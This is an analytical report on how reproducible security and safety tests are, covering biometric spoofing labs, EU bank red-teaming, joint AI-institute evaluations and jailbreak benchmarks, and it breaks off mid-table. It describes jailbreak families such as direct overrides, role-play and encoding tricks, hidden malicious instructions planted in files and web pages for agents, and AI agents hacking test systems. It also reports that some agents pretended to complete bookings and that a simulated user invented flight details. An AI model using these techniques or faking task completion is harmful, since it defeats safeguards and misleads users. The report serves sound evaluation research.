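A laboratory must comply with ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. According to the accreditation policy of the FIDO Alliance (2019), it also needs at least two years' experience of testing with live people and some experience with fake fingers or faces. It can prove its competence with an existing accreditation, such as a licence under Common Criteria, the chip evaluation scheme, if it has evaluated biometric products under that accreditation.

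Under the policy, a product's manufacturer also may not own the laboratory without FIDO's agreement, and the laboratory may not evaluate a product it helped design. Applicants must report the share of their revenue that comes from each of their ten largest manufacturer customers. Testers attend training and take an exam, and the laboratory must renew its approval every three years.

None of the six steps in FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Accredited Biometric Laboratories* involves several laboratories testing the same sensor. Such a trial would be simpler than in fire testing, because the test doesn't destroy the sensor. An organiser could send the same sensor model to every approved laboratory and compare the rates for each species of fake. If the laboratories then swapped fakes and repeated the test, the organiser could tell how much of the difference between laboratories came from making the fakes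 and how much from presenting them.

Laboratories can also run their own schemes under the same ISO standard, with different pass marks. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) describes the American laboratory's Level 2 test, which used five species and 750 attempts and allowed a success rate of 1%. A product with a true rate of 3% for every species would probably have passed FIDO's 7% limit and almost certainly failed iBeta's test. Both results would have been correct, so a claim of conformity to ISO/IEC 30107-3 means little without the name of the scheme.

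### Video that bypasses the camera

An attacker with a deepfake can play it on a tablet held in front of the camera, or can skip the camera and feed the video straight into the app as if the camera had recorded it, which is called an injection attack. ISO/IEC (2023) covers only attacks at the capture device, so it excludes injection. A product can therefore stop all 2,100 fakes and still accept the same video when it is injected.

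Under FIDO's current rules, the manufacturer of a selfie app documents its protections against injection, and the laboratory checks only that the documentation meets the requirement. FIDO says later versions may add penetration testing, in which the laboratory would try to defeat the protections.

Work on separate standards for injection attacks began early but has moved slowly. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the European Association for Biometrics were examining these attacks in 2021 (Biometric Update, *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*). CEN, a European standards body, published the technical specification CEN/TS 18099 in late November 2024. It covers protection against both the fake content and the method of injecting it, and includes a check that genuine users still get through (CEN, 2024). It leaves presentation attacks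 to ISO/IEC 30107, so a buyer concerned about both kinds of attack needs two sets of results.

The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, starts from the CEN document. National members approved the project in a ballot that closed in December 2024, and a first working draft followed in April 2025. ISO/IEC still listed it as a working draft in June 2026. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication year. Meanwhile, laboratories test against the European document.

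Part of the difficulty is that injection attacks fall under both biometrics and information security. ISO set up a joint group of experts from the two fields, and Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* describes their discussions about reconciling their approaches. Biometric testers count successes over many attempts, which makes sense when a gelatin cast works on one press and fails on the next. But software that impersonates a camera may work every time once an attacker has it running, so the success rate shows little more than whether the app can be beaten, and the effort needed to get the software working is more informative. The European Association for Biometrics expects the new standard to weight attacks by their complexity, which would bring it closer to the points scale for chips.

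## Banks tested by red teams under European rules

The European Union's rules for testing banks specify who takes part, how long the attack lasts, which documents the participants write and who approves them, but they leave the choice of attacks almost entirely open. FIDO's rules for biometric sensors, by contrast, specify which kinds of fake a laboratory makes and how often it presents each one.

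In a threat-led penetration test, skilled testers study the criminals or foreign states most likely to target a financial firm, then imitate them against the firm's live systems without most of its staff knowing. An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system, while a threat-led test also covers people and procedures, including whether the security staff notice the intruders and how they respond.

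In 2018, the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming), a common framework for these tests that each country could choose whether to adopt. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made the tests a legal duty for large firms. DORA's technical standard for them, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), supplies the details and follows TIBER-EU closely. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for the largest euro-area banks, describes the law as the "what" and TIBER-EU as the "how".

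### From notification to repair plan

The technical standard covers systemically important banks, payment firms that handle more than €150 billion a year, clearing houses, securities depositories, and the largest exchanges and insurers. An authority can exempt a firm if it finds that the risks do not justify a test. The remaining firms must complete a test at least every three years, though the authority can ask them to test more or less often.

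| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The firm chooses what to test and hires the testers | Up to 6 months to submit the scope |
| Threat intelligence | An outside company works out who might attack the firm, and how | Usually about 4 weeks |
| Attack | The testers carry out the scenarios on live systems | At least 12 weeks |
| Replay | Testers and defenders write reports and go through the attack together | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end |
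| Repair plan | The firm summarises the findings and plans the fixes | Within 8 weeks of the authority accepting both reports |

A firm that used all the time allowed, with the shortest permitted attack, would take about 14 months, not counting the authority's approvals.

A control team, a small group of insiders, manages the test. The blue team, the staff who defend the firm's systems, is not told about the test until the attack is over. In preparation, the firm lists all its critical functions and explains why each is in or out of the test. For those included, it proposes flags, the objectives the testers will try to reach. A flag might be the ability to alter a payment order. The firm's board and then the authority approve the resulting document.

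The threat intelligence company looks for leaked passwords, exposed software and revealing posts by employees, and identifies attackers with a motive. It proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. Together, these must cover service interruption, data corruption and information theft. At most one may involve a threat that has not yet appeared.

The testers turn the scenarios into a plan and report on progress every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can still test the later stages. The testers only record this help, whereas chip evaluators who use special samples also score the attack as it would be without them. If the blue team catches the testers, the control team looks for a way to continue the test in secret.

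Once the attack ends, the blue team learns what happened. For each step in the testers' report, it lists what it detected and the log entries that prove it, and the two teams then replay the attack together. The findings are better supported than most red-team results because the defenders check them against their own records. The firm's repair plan must give each finding a root cause, a remedy and a person or department responsible.

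### The testers and the authority

An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. Between them they must have worked on at least five previous assignments. They also need five references, insurance, and either certification from an accreditation body or a commitment to a formal code of conduct. In exceptional circumstances, a firm can hire testers who don't meet some of the technical standard's criteria, provided it takes and records steps to reduce the added risk.

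Some firms may use their own staff as testers, but they must hire outside testers for every third test. The largest euro-area banks must always use outside testers, and every firm must get its threat intelligence from an outside company.

These criteria measure experience, which is only a rough guide to skill. The technical standard contains no proficiency test in which several red teams attack the same target.

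The authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate. They approve the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, and they receive the weekly progress reports. The firm may not contract with testers the authority considers unqualified. The European Commission encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising the same firm during the test, partly to protect the test's value as a learning exercise.

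### What the attestation covers

At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the test met the legal requirements, which does not certify that the bank is secure. The attestation gives the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack in days, any outside suppliers who took part, whether the testers were internal, and the documents the authority examined. It need not mention flags, findings or scores.

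The attestation must also state whether the firm used an exception under "Article 5(3)", but Article 5 of the technical standard has only two paragraphs. The drafters probably meant the exception for underqualified testers, which is in Article 7. A foreign authority that relies on the attestation would want to know whether the firm used that exception.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) states that a test does not end in a "pass or fail". A bank whose testers reach every flag in three weeks can receive the same attestation as one whose testers reach none in twelve. If a certifier issued this kind of attestation for a chatbot, buyers would learn that a qualified team had attacked it for twelve weeks, but not whether the attacks had succeeded.

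A firm can still lose its attestation by running the test badly. A test manager can invalidate a test if the testers do not do their job, if anyone cheats, or if the test does not stay secret. For the largest euro-area banks, the ECB can also order a new test.

The findings go to the bank's supervisors, who assess them separately. Supervisors score banks on cyber risk in the ECB's yearly review of each bank, not in the test itself. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the latest review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores.

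### Recognition across borders

Suppose an insurer in Dublin also does business in Warsaw and Rome. Under the technical standard, the Irish authority leads one test. Separate tests for each country would mean three covert attacks of at least 12 weeks each. The Irish authority notifies the authorities it considers relevant, which have 20 working days to ask to observe or to assign a test manager of their own. Observers receive the scope, the summary of findings, the repair plan and the attestation.

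The Polish authority only has to assume that the Irish authority required the same steps, which it can check from the documents without an interlaboratory trial. With a laboratory report, it would have to assume that a second laboratory would have found the same result. The ECB also hosts a centre that checks whether the national versions of TIBER-EU are compatible. However, the Polish authority does not learn whether another red team would have broken in, so it has to judge the findings for itself.

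### Why the rules leave the attacks open

Threats to banks can change faster than anyone can revise a list of attacks. Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) describes a letter of 7 July 2026 from the ECB to the heads of the largest euro-area banks. The ECB warned that new AI models find software flaws and write working attack code at unprecedented speed, and demanded action plans by the end of October. An intelligence company that began work on a bank the next day could include attackers who use such models in its scenarios. By contrast, a new version of the chip industry's attack guidance took most of a year to go through the European procedure.

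The three-year interval weakens this advantage. A bank that finished its test in spring 2026 may not face another until 2029 unless the authority asks for one sooner. Until then, its attestation will show only that it was tested against the threats of early 2026.

Leaving the choice of attacks open also makes it hard for a bank's defenders to rehearse for the test. The test must be kept secret from them to show how they normally react, since staff who expect an intruder are more alert than usual. Running the test twice on the same bank would not measure its repeatability, because the defenders will have learned from the first attack and the bank will have begun repairs.

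### Why results cannot rank banks

Suppose one bank's testers reach two of three flags with one leg-up, and another's reach one of five with none. The second bank may be safer, or it may have chosen harder flags, or its testers may have been weaker. An authority could form an opinion from both reports, but it could not rank the banks with any confidence.

The bank also chooses and pays the testers, and weaker testers leave it with a shorter repair plan. The authority's approvals make it harder to hire an obviously poor team, but they help much less when a qualified team overlooks the best way to break in.

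Experiments with several testers on one target suggest that this happens often. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) hired ten professionals to attack the same university network of about 8,000 machines for up to ten hours each. Each tester found between 3 and 13 valid vulnerabilities, and together they found 49 different ones. Most testers found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two testers. The ten submitted 69 valid findings, so the average tester found about 14% of what the group found, and the best found 27%.

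Even as a group, the ten people missed a vulnerability on an older server. An AI system that the researchers had built used it to break in, in both of the system's configurations.

However, all ten professionals found at least one critical vulnerability that gave them control of a system. They would have agreed that a capable attacker could get in, but disagreed about most of the ways to do it. Whether testers reached a flag may therefore be more reproducible than a list of weaknesses, at least for a target with many weak points. At a well-defended bank with perhaps only one route in, the result could depend on whether the team found it.

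Lin and colleagues' figures probably overstate the variation in a full threat-led test. Ten hours is much shorter than an ordinary penetration test, which usually lasts one to two weeks, or a threat-led test, which lasts 12 weeks. A longer test would give each tester time to find more of what the others found. The network's IT staff also knew about the exercise and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

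More time may not remove the differences, because testers search where experience has taught them to look. The practitioners interviewed for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) credited their intuition to earlier assignments, hacking competitions and past jobs as programmers. Testers may overlook many weaknesses in areas they habitually ignore.

An authority could study these differences without attacking a bank twice. It could give two qualified teams the same approved scope and intelligence report, then compare the attack plan each one writes. European fire laboratories did something similar when they compared their interpretations of a draft façade test before running it.

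### AI attackers on a fixed target

AI testers can repeat an attack on an identical copy of the target, with no memory of the last attempt. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four AI models each attacked a machine with three deliberately weak services 100 times, using the same instructions and control program. A run was a full success if the model broke into all three.

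Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 56, and qwen2.5-coder:14b, a small open model, in 25. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 61, but service outages cut short the other 39, so this figure shows little about the model's consistency. Claude also ran with a more random setting than the others.

Two randomly chosen runs of GPT-4o-mini would agree on whether the attack fully succeeded about 51% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Its 100 runs went through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences. If one laboratory ran the attack once with Gemini and another ran it once with qwen, their results would agree about a third of the time. All four models were small or dated, and stronger ones might be more consistent against such an easy target.

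Repeating the attack solves part of the problem with little extra work. If runs are independent, even qwen would have about a 94% chance of at least one full success in ten runs. Erdem notes that earlier studies typically made only 1 to 10 runs per model, too few to show how much the results vary.

Repeated tests can produce similar numbers of findings even when the findings themselves differ. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model scanned the same version of Pillow, an image-processing library, ten times. Nine of the runs reported between 128 and 147 findings each, but the ten runs produced 243 different findings in all. Of these, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

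People later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow. An earlier, rule-based stage of the scan had passed only five of them to the AI model, so the scan would have missed the other 16 even if all ten runs had agreed.

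## Government institutes running the same AI tests

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models, and since late 2024 these institutes have run joint exercises through an international network. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a December 2025 press release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), announced that the network had changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

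In only some of the exercises did several institutes run the same test on the same model, as an interlaboratory trial requires.

| Exercise | Models and tests | Who ran the tests | What other members did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | One model, public question sets | US, UK and Singapore, separately | Discussed the results |
| Multilingual round, 2025 | Two models, ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran one language each | Translated prompts, labelled replies |
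| Agent round, safety strand, July 2025 | Two models, nine languages | Singapore | Translated tasks, labelled records; France and Korea ran variations |
| Agent round, cybersecurity strand, July 2025 | Two models, two sets of hacking tasks | UK, EU and Australia | Canada, Kenya and Korea helped analyse the results |
| Data-leakage exercise, June 2026 | Three models, 12 office tasks | Singapore and Korea, separately | Took no part |

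### The pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. One test was GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. Each institute showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model answered 96.4% of the problems correctly in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in the Singaporean one.

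The institutes then shared their code and logs, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer from each reply and to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning. Correcting Singapore's figure to 96.2% cut the standard deviation of the three results from 3.4 points to 0.9. The American and British institutes had reported margins of about half a point, far smaller than the gap caused by the answer-reading code. Each of these problems has one right answer, and the test involves no attacker and no dispute over what counts as harm.

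Correcting an outlying result is reasonable, but it makes the final agreement overstate how reproducible the method is. An institute whose result is already close to the others' has little reason to look for mistakes in its own code. The network discussed pre-registration, which means writing down the method and analysis before testing begins.

The second comparison used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. Britain gave the model basic instructions and Singapore added four examples. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving their prompt. The scores were 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US, on a scale of 0 to 100.

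The institutes varied their prompts deliberately, so there was no mistake to correct. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.7 points. Multiplying it by 2.8, as in a fire-test round robin, suggests that scores from two institutes free to write their own prompts could differ by 13 points. With a pass mark of 80, a certifier would have passed the model on Washington's score and failed it on London's and Singapore's.

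### One operator, many annotators

For the multilingual round, the network mostly stopped running the test in parallel. Singapore ran about 700 prompts in each language that had a full translation, on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks. Another model judged each reply, and people in the member countries then labelled the replies in their own languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in full.

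Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves, with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups. This part came closest to an interlaboratory trial. Japan's chapter reports that 63.7% of the Japanese jailbreak prompts succeeded against one model, but does not compare that figure with Singapore's result for the same prompts.

The network checked the judge against human labels. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese replies, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and less than 5% in four of the ten languages. Most often, the judge had accepted a reply that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

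Japan's detailed counts show that using the judge instead of people can change whether a model passes. On 400 Japanese prompts, people found 81 of one model's replies unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of them. For the other model, people found 30 and the judge caught 11. The judge flagged no replies that people had found acceptable. If a certifier allowed up to 5% unacceptable replies, the second model would pass on the judge's count (2.8%) and fail on the human count (7.5%).

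The people who labelled these replies could see the judge's verdict and the model's name, which may have biased their labels towards the judge's. If so, the true disagreement was larger.

Human labels also varied for reasons unrelated to the models. A French annotator thought a reply about disabling copyright protection was detailed enough to act on, while the English annotator thought a similar reply was not. In Korea, a reviewer changed their mind after seeing the same reply again. Canada's team judged the Cantonese replies under Canadian law. T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to invite a copyright violation did not do so there. On that prompt, laboratories in different countries could follow the same written method and correctly reach different verdicts.

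### The agent round: labelling what an agent did

An AI agent can use tools, such as an email account or a file store, to carry out a task in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's tests of agents. The safety strand had 156 tasks in each of nine languages and covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran every task once for each model in each language.

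In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed by refusing. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were harmless requests that a careless agent could handle unsafely, for example by posting a list of messages when one of them contained a password.

An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by using a tool badly, so the pass rate measured competence as well as safety. Canada's team found that one model resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The team suspected the model could not follow the instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

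Pass rates ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages for the larger model, Model A, and from 14% to 35% for Model B. If the true pass rate is 50%, two results on 156 tasks can differ by 11 points by chance. Translation adds to the variation, as when an agent failed some tasks because a name was spelled differently in the task and the tool.

Two judge models and human annotators read the full record of each agent's steps. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, gives averages of about 23% and 28%.

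Some disagreements were plain errors. For example, the judges classed a task as harmless even though it asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts. France's team noticed that the instructions made the judges identify the type of task, which the institutes already knew, so it tried shorter instructions without this step.

Other disagreements came from rules that people also interpreted differently. For example, some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question. Annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the harm had not happened.

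Annotators also disagreed with each other about whether the same record showed harm. They had no agreed answer on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, or whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. When a record was unclear, some annotators still chose pass or fail, while others marked it "not applicable", which removed it from the comparison with the judges.

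Seah and colleagues do not report how often annotators disagreed with each other, so readers can't tell how much of the 15% to 41% disagreement between judges and annotators comes from judge error. If two careful people disagree on 15% of records, a judge that disagrees with one of them at the same rate may be as good as a person.

Most of the national chapters compare their own language with English. Singapore ran the English tests once, yet the chapters report different results for them. Model A's English pass rate is 57.1% in Canada's chapter, 59.5% in Korea's and 60% in France's. Of 25 harmless English tasks, Model B passed seven (28%) according to Japan's chapter and three (12%) according to Australia's, although the two chapters agree on Model B's results for harmful requests. The report does not explain these differences. Australia, Japan and Korea had each checked Singapore's English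 labels, so they may have resolved doubtful records differently.

This strand therefore tested annotators more than laboratories, and only incompletely, because most languages had labels from only one country. Low Telugu scores could be due to the model, the translation or a strict Telugu annotator.

### The agent round: hacking tasks

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on two public sets of hacking exercises, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones). In most of the tasks, the agent has to break into something to find a hidden string of text.

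The three bodies began from a common baseline to make sure their set-ups were consistent. They set the temperature to 0.7, allowed ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, and gave the agents tools for running commands and Python programs. Seah and colleagues don't publish each institute's baseline scores, so readers can't check whether the set-ups were consistent. Those scores would have been the most useful figures in the exercise for conformity assessment.

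Each body then changed different settings.

| Setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%; Model F's changed little |
| Token limit | From 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Instructions | Added reasoning instructions, or a worked example | On Intercode, Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% or 62.8%, and Model F from 56.5% to 55.6% or 50.8% |
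| Tools | Removed the Python tool or the command tools | Slightly lower scores; without Python, token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F |

In a statistical model fitted to all the runs, only temperature had a clear effect, and only on Model E. The choice of task set mattered far more than any setting. In the safety strand, Korea tested temperatures from 0 to 1 on Model A and found no significant difference.

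Model F was set to choose each next token from the 64 most likely, and Model E had no such limit, which may be why the extra randomness from a higher temperature hurt only Model E. A test method that specifies only "temperature 0.7" therefore leaves part of the randomness unspecified. The report is also inconsistent about which model got worse. It is Model E in the detailed analysis but Model F in the closing list of findings and in UK AISI's summary.

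Results often differed between attempts at the same task. Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks (49%), and Model F did so in 45 (57%). If a laboratory had made only one attempt per task, its results on about half the tasks would have depended on chance.

The uncertainty in the average score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Further attempts probably could not make up for having only 79 tasks. Five attempts may therefore be enough to estimate an average. They are not enough if a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, because that score keeps rising with the number of attempts.

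Some failures came from the test setup rather than the models. In Intercode's task 7, the agent had to download a file, and all 20 attempts failed. The analysts could open the file in an ordinary browser, so the test machine's network connection was probably at fault. The instructions for task 79 called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

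A keyword search of the logs found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The search was crude, since a word like "timeout" can also come from an agent's own slow program. A better agent could have worked around many of the faults, but the scores were probably still too low. Agreement between laboratories would not reveal a faulty task, since they would all share the error. Results by institute would have helped here too, because a misnamed file fails everywhere, while a blocked connection may fail at only one institute.

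### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes the exercise that most resembles a proper trial. Institutes in Singapore and Korea each wrote six scenarios, then both ran all 12. None of the scenarios involved an attacker. In one, an assistant has to send meeting notes to another company without revealing that its own employer is thinking of suing that company.

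The institutes used the same three models, number of runs (ten per scenario and model), judge and scoring criteria. Each built its own software and tools and set its own limits on how long an agent could run. In both institutes' tests, a model played the user, but in Singapore it conversed with the agent directly, while in Korea it answered only when the agent called on it. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for doing the job correctly and every applicable criterion for handling data safely.

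| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs | Singapore's, with unfinished runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 58.3% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 33.3% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 16.7% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that the differences show how hard it is to reproduce results with independently built software. Their figures are more encouraging for five of the six pairs, in which the two results differ by less than 5 points. In the last column, calculated from their counts, the results in one of the pairs are level. Singapore had left out 17 runs that hit its limit, while Korea had no such runs. A written method would need a rule for unfinished runs.

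However, each figure is based on only 60 runs. At a true rate of 25%, two such results can differ by about 16 points by chance alone, so the exercise could have missed moderate real differences.

Model B's gap, 58.3% against 35.0%, is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce one that wide only about once in a hundred times. The agent handled data safely in nearly every run at both institutes, so the gap came from how often it did the job correctly. Model B met 91% of the individual correctness criteria in Singapore and 86% in Korea, and the scoring rule widened this difference because missing one criterion fails the whole run. Baek and colleagues do not identify which part of the set-up was responsible.

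The institutes also disagreed on which model met the most correctness criteria on Korea's scenarios. It was Model B in Singapore's runs and Model A in Korea's. Both institutes found Model B the safest on both sets of scenarios.

Even the safety scores need careful interpretation, because the institutes excluded any safety criterion that an agent didn't get far enough to be tested on. For example, an agent that sends no email can't be tested on whether it leaks a password by email. On Korea's scenarios, this excluded 2.5% of Model C's safety criteria in Singapore's runs and 19.1% in Korea's, so the two scores are based on different sets of criteria.

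Judging went much better than in the agent round. The institutes had replaced broad questions with five to fifteen factual ones per task, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password used by software). When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the judge on 405 of 408 criteria for Singapore's runs and 390 of 408 for Korea's. The three disagreements in Singapore's sample still affected about one run in twelve, and could change a run's result when a single criterion decides it.

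The simulated user also made errors. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, it began acting as the assistant and offered to help the agent. In one of Korea's runs, when an agent could not find a flight confirmation, the simulated user made up a reservation number and flight times, which the agent then relied on. Some agents concluded that the booking site was a demonstration and pretended to book.

### What the institutes changed

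The network changed its methods after each round. After the multilingual exercise, it kept the judge's verdicts out of the annotators' main sheet, used two judges and asked annotators to record problems such as invented facts separately from pass or fail. After the agent round, Singapore and Korea built more realistic tools, scored safety separately from correctness and ran each scenario ten times. The two countries do not mention registering their analysis in advance, which the network had discussed after the pilot.

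The network, now called NAAIMES, published its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. It advises evaluators always to score outputs in a comparable way, but prompts and settings may vary with the purpose, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do. That flexibility is sensible for measuring ability, but it leaves open the choice that separated the pilot's reading scores by 9 points.

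The guidance also excludes red-teaming and largely excludes tests of agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's July meeting in Seoul, says that members will turn to agents next but does not announce another joint test.

### What a proper round robin would add

As a first improvement, the UK, the EU and Australia could, at almost no cost, publish their separate baseline scores on the hacking tasks. Any difference beyond what repeated attempts can explain would be variation between laboratories.

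The network also needs more institutes to run each test. With two laboratories, the true spread between laboratories could plausibly be from half to 30 times the estimated spread. With three, the upper end is about six times the estimate. If all ten members took part, the range would narrow to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

Annotators need a separate trial. An organiser could send every member the same 100 agent records, without the judge's verdicts, and count how often the members' annotators agree. Members could work in a common language so that translation does not affect the result.

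Singapore and Korea could find the cause of Model B's gap by exchanging parts of their test setups. If Korea ran the scenarios with Singapore's simulated user and the gap closed, the simulated user would be the cause. Both would need to test the same frozen version of the model, which is easier with an open model. Even then, according to the pilot's report, results can depend on the hardware and on quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory).

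None of the exercises tested whether institutes agree when they choose their own attacks. The jailbreak prompts and hidden instructions came mostly from public collections, and the organisers fixed them in advance. An open trial could test this by giving each institute the same model, threat model, time and budget, and having it write its own attacks within agreed test families. If every institute also ran one fixed set of prompts, the organiser could estimate how much of the disagreement came from the institutes' set-ups and how much from the attackers.

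## Two jailbreak test suites, from MLCommons and FAR.AI

The government institutes mostly ran attacks that the organisers had fixed in advance. In 2026, MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published jailbreak tests built from families of attack. This lets testers replace individual attacks without designing a new test.

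| | MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 | FAR.AI Minimal Standard v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2026 | July 2026 |
| Systems tested | Eight open-weight models, which anyone can download | Seven closed models from four developers |
| Harmful requests | 264, covering 11 kinds of harm | 360, covering weapons and cyberattacks |
| Attacks | 11 known attacks | 1,500 combinations of 67 techniques |
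| Main result | Share of unsafe replies, converted into a grade | Number of combinations that work on most requests, and the cost of finding one |

### Sorting attacks by how they work

Version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark (October 2025) set out how to measure resistance to jailbreaks, version 0.7 (February 2026) classified the attacks, and version 1.0 combined the two. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) presents the taxonomy, which covers only attacks that fit in a single message and groups them by how they get past a model's safeguards. It has four families, eight categories and 17 leaves, the smallest groups.

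| Family | What the attacker does | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the wording or spelling but keeps the meaning | Plain perturbations; perturbations built for reuse |
| Encoding abuse | Puts the request into another representation or format | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to drop its rules or play a part | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
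| Composition and ordering | Arranges the parts of a message to disguise the request | Framing and deception; fragment assembly |

Each attack belongs to exactly one leaf category, based on its main mechanism. Without this rule, two laboratories could put the same attack in different categories and report different success rates from identical replies. The rule also helps decide how different two attacks must be to count separately, which FIDO's biometric tests leave to the laboratory. Two rewordings that work the same way share a leaf.

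The taxonomy leaves out attacks that mix several techniques when none is clearly dominant. FAR.AI's test consists largely of mixed attacks, so the taxonomy may not cover many of them.

MLCommons's results also cover at most 11 of its own 17 leaves. Version 1.0 included at least one attack from each of the eight categories, but MLCommons dropped the only framing and deception attack from the results because its automatic judge could not handle the replies. That left 11 attacks.

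MLCommons published no results with version 0.7. Maple and colleagues explained that the judge might be accurate on some families of attack and poor on others, which would make comparisons between models misleading. They wanted the next release to measure the judge's reliability for each family and to be reproducible across organisations. But version 1.0 gives only overall error rates for the judge and describes a single run of the test.

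### Testing each request twice

The measure at the centre of the benchmark comes from Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, the version 0.5 paper. The tester sends each harmful request to the model twice, once as it stands and once inside an attack, and the same judge reads both replies. The Resilience Gap is the difference between the two shares of safe replies:

Resilience Gap = safe replies to plain requests − safe replies under attack

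A model that replies safely to 95% of plain requests and 80% of attacked ones has a gap of 15 percentage points. Some earlier success rates were inflated because researchers counted requests that a model would have answered without an attack. Pairing plain and attacked requests largely corrects this, because such a request raises the unsafe share in both conditions.

However, the gap is a poor way to rank models. Suppose model A gives unsafe replies to 2% of plain requests and 12% of attacked ones, and model B to 30% and 33%. B has the smaller gap but is nearly three times as likely to give an unsafe reply under attack. Goel and colleagues suggest that companies set a maximum acceptable gap for each kind of harm before release. If that limit were the only test, it would favour B, and a developer could meet it by making a model worse at refusing plain requests.

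### What version 1.0 found

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the full benchmark. The team ran about 12,000 public practice prompts from AILuminate, the consortium's general safety test, on 12 models. It kept the prompts that drew unsafe replies from at least two models and ranked them by how many models replied safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 prompts for each kind of harm from the top of the ranking. Most models refuse these requests when asked plainly, so there are refusals for an attack to overcome. The benchmark's rates therefore describe this selection and are weak evidence about harmful requests in general.

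Across the eight models, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The kinds of harm differed widely:

| Kind of harm | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Gap |
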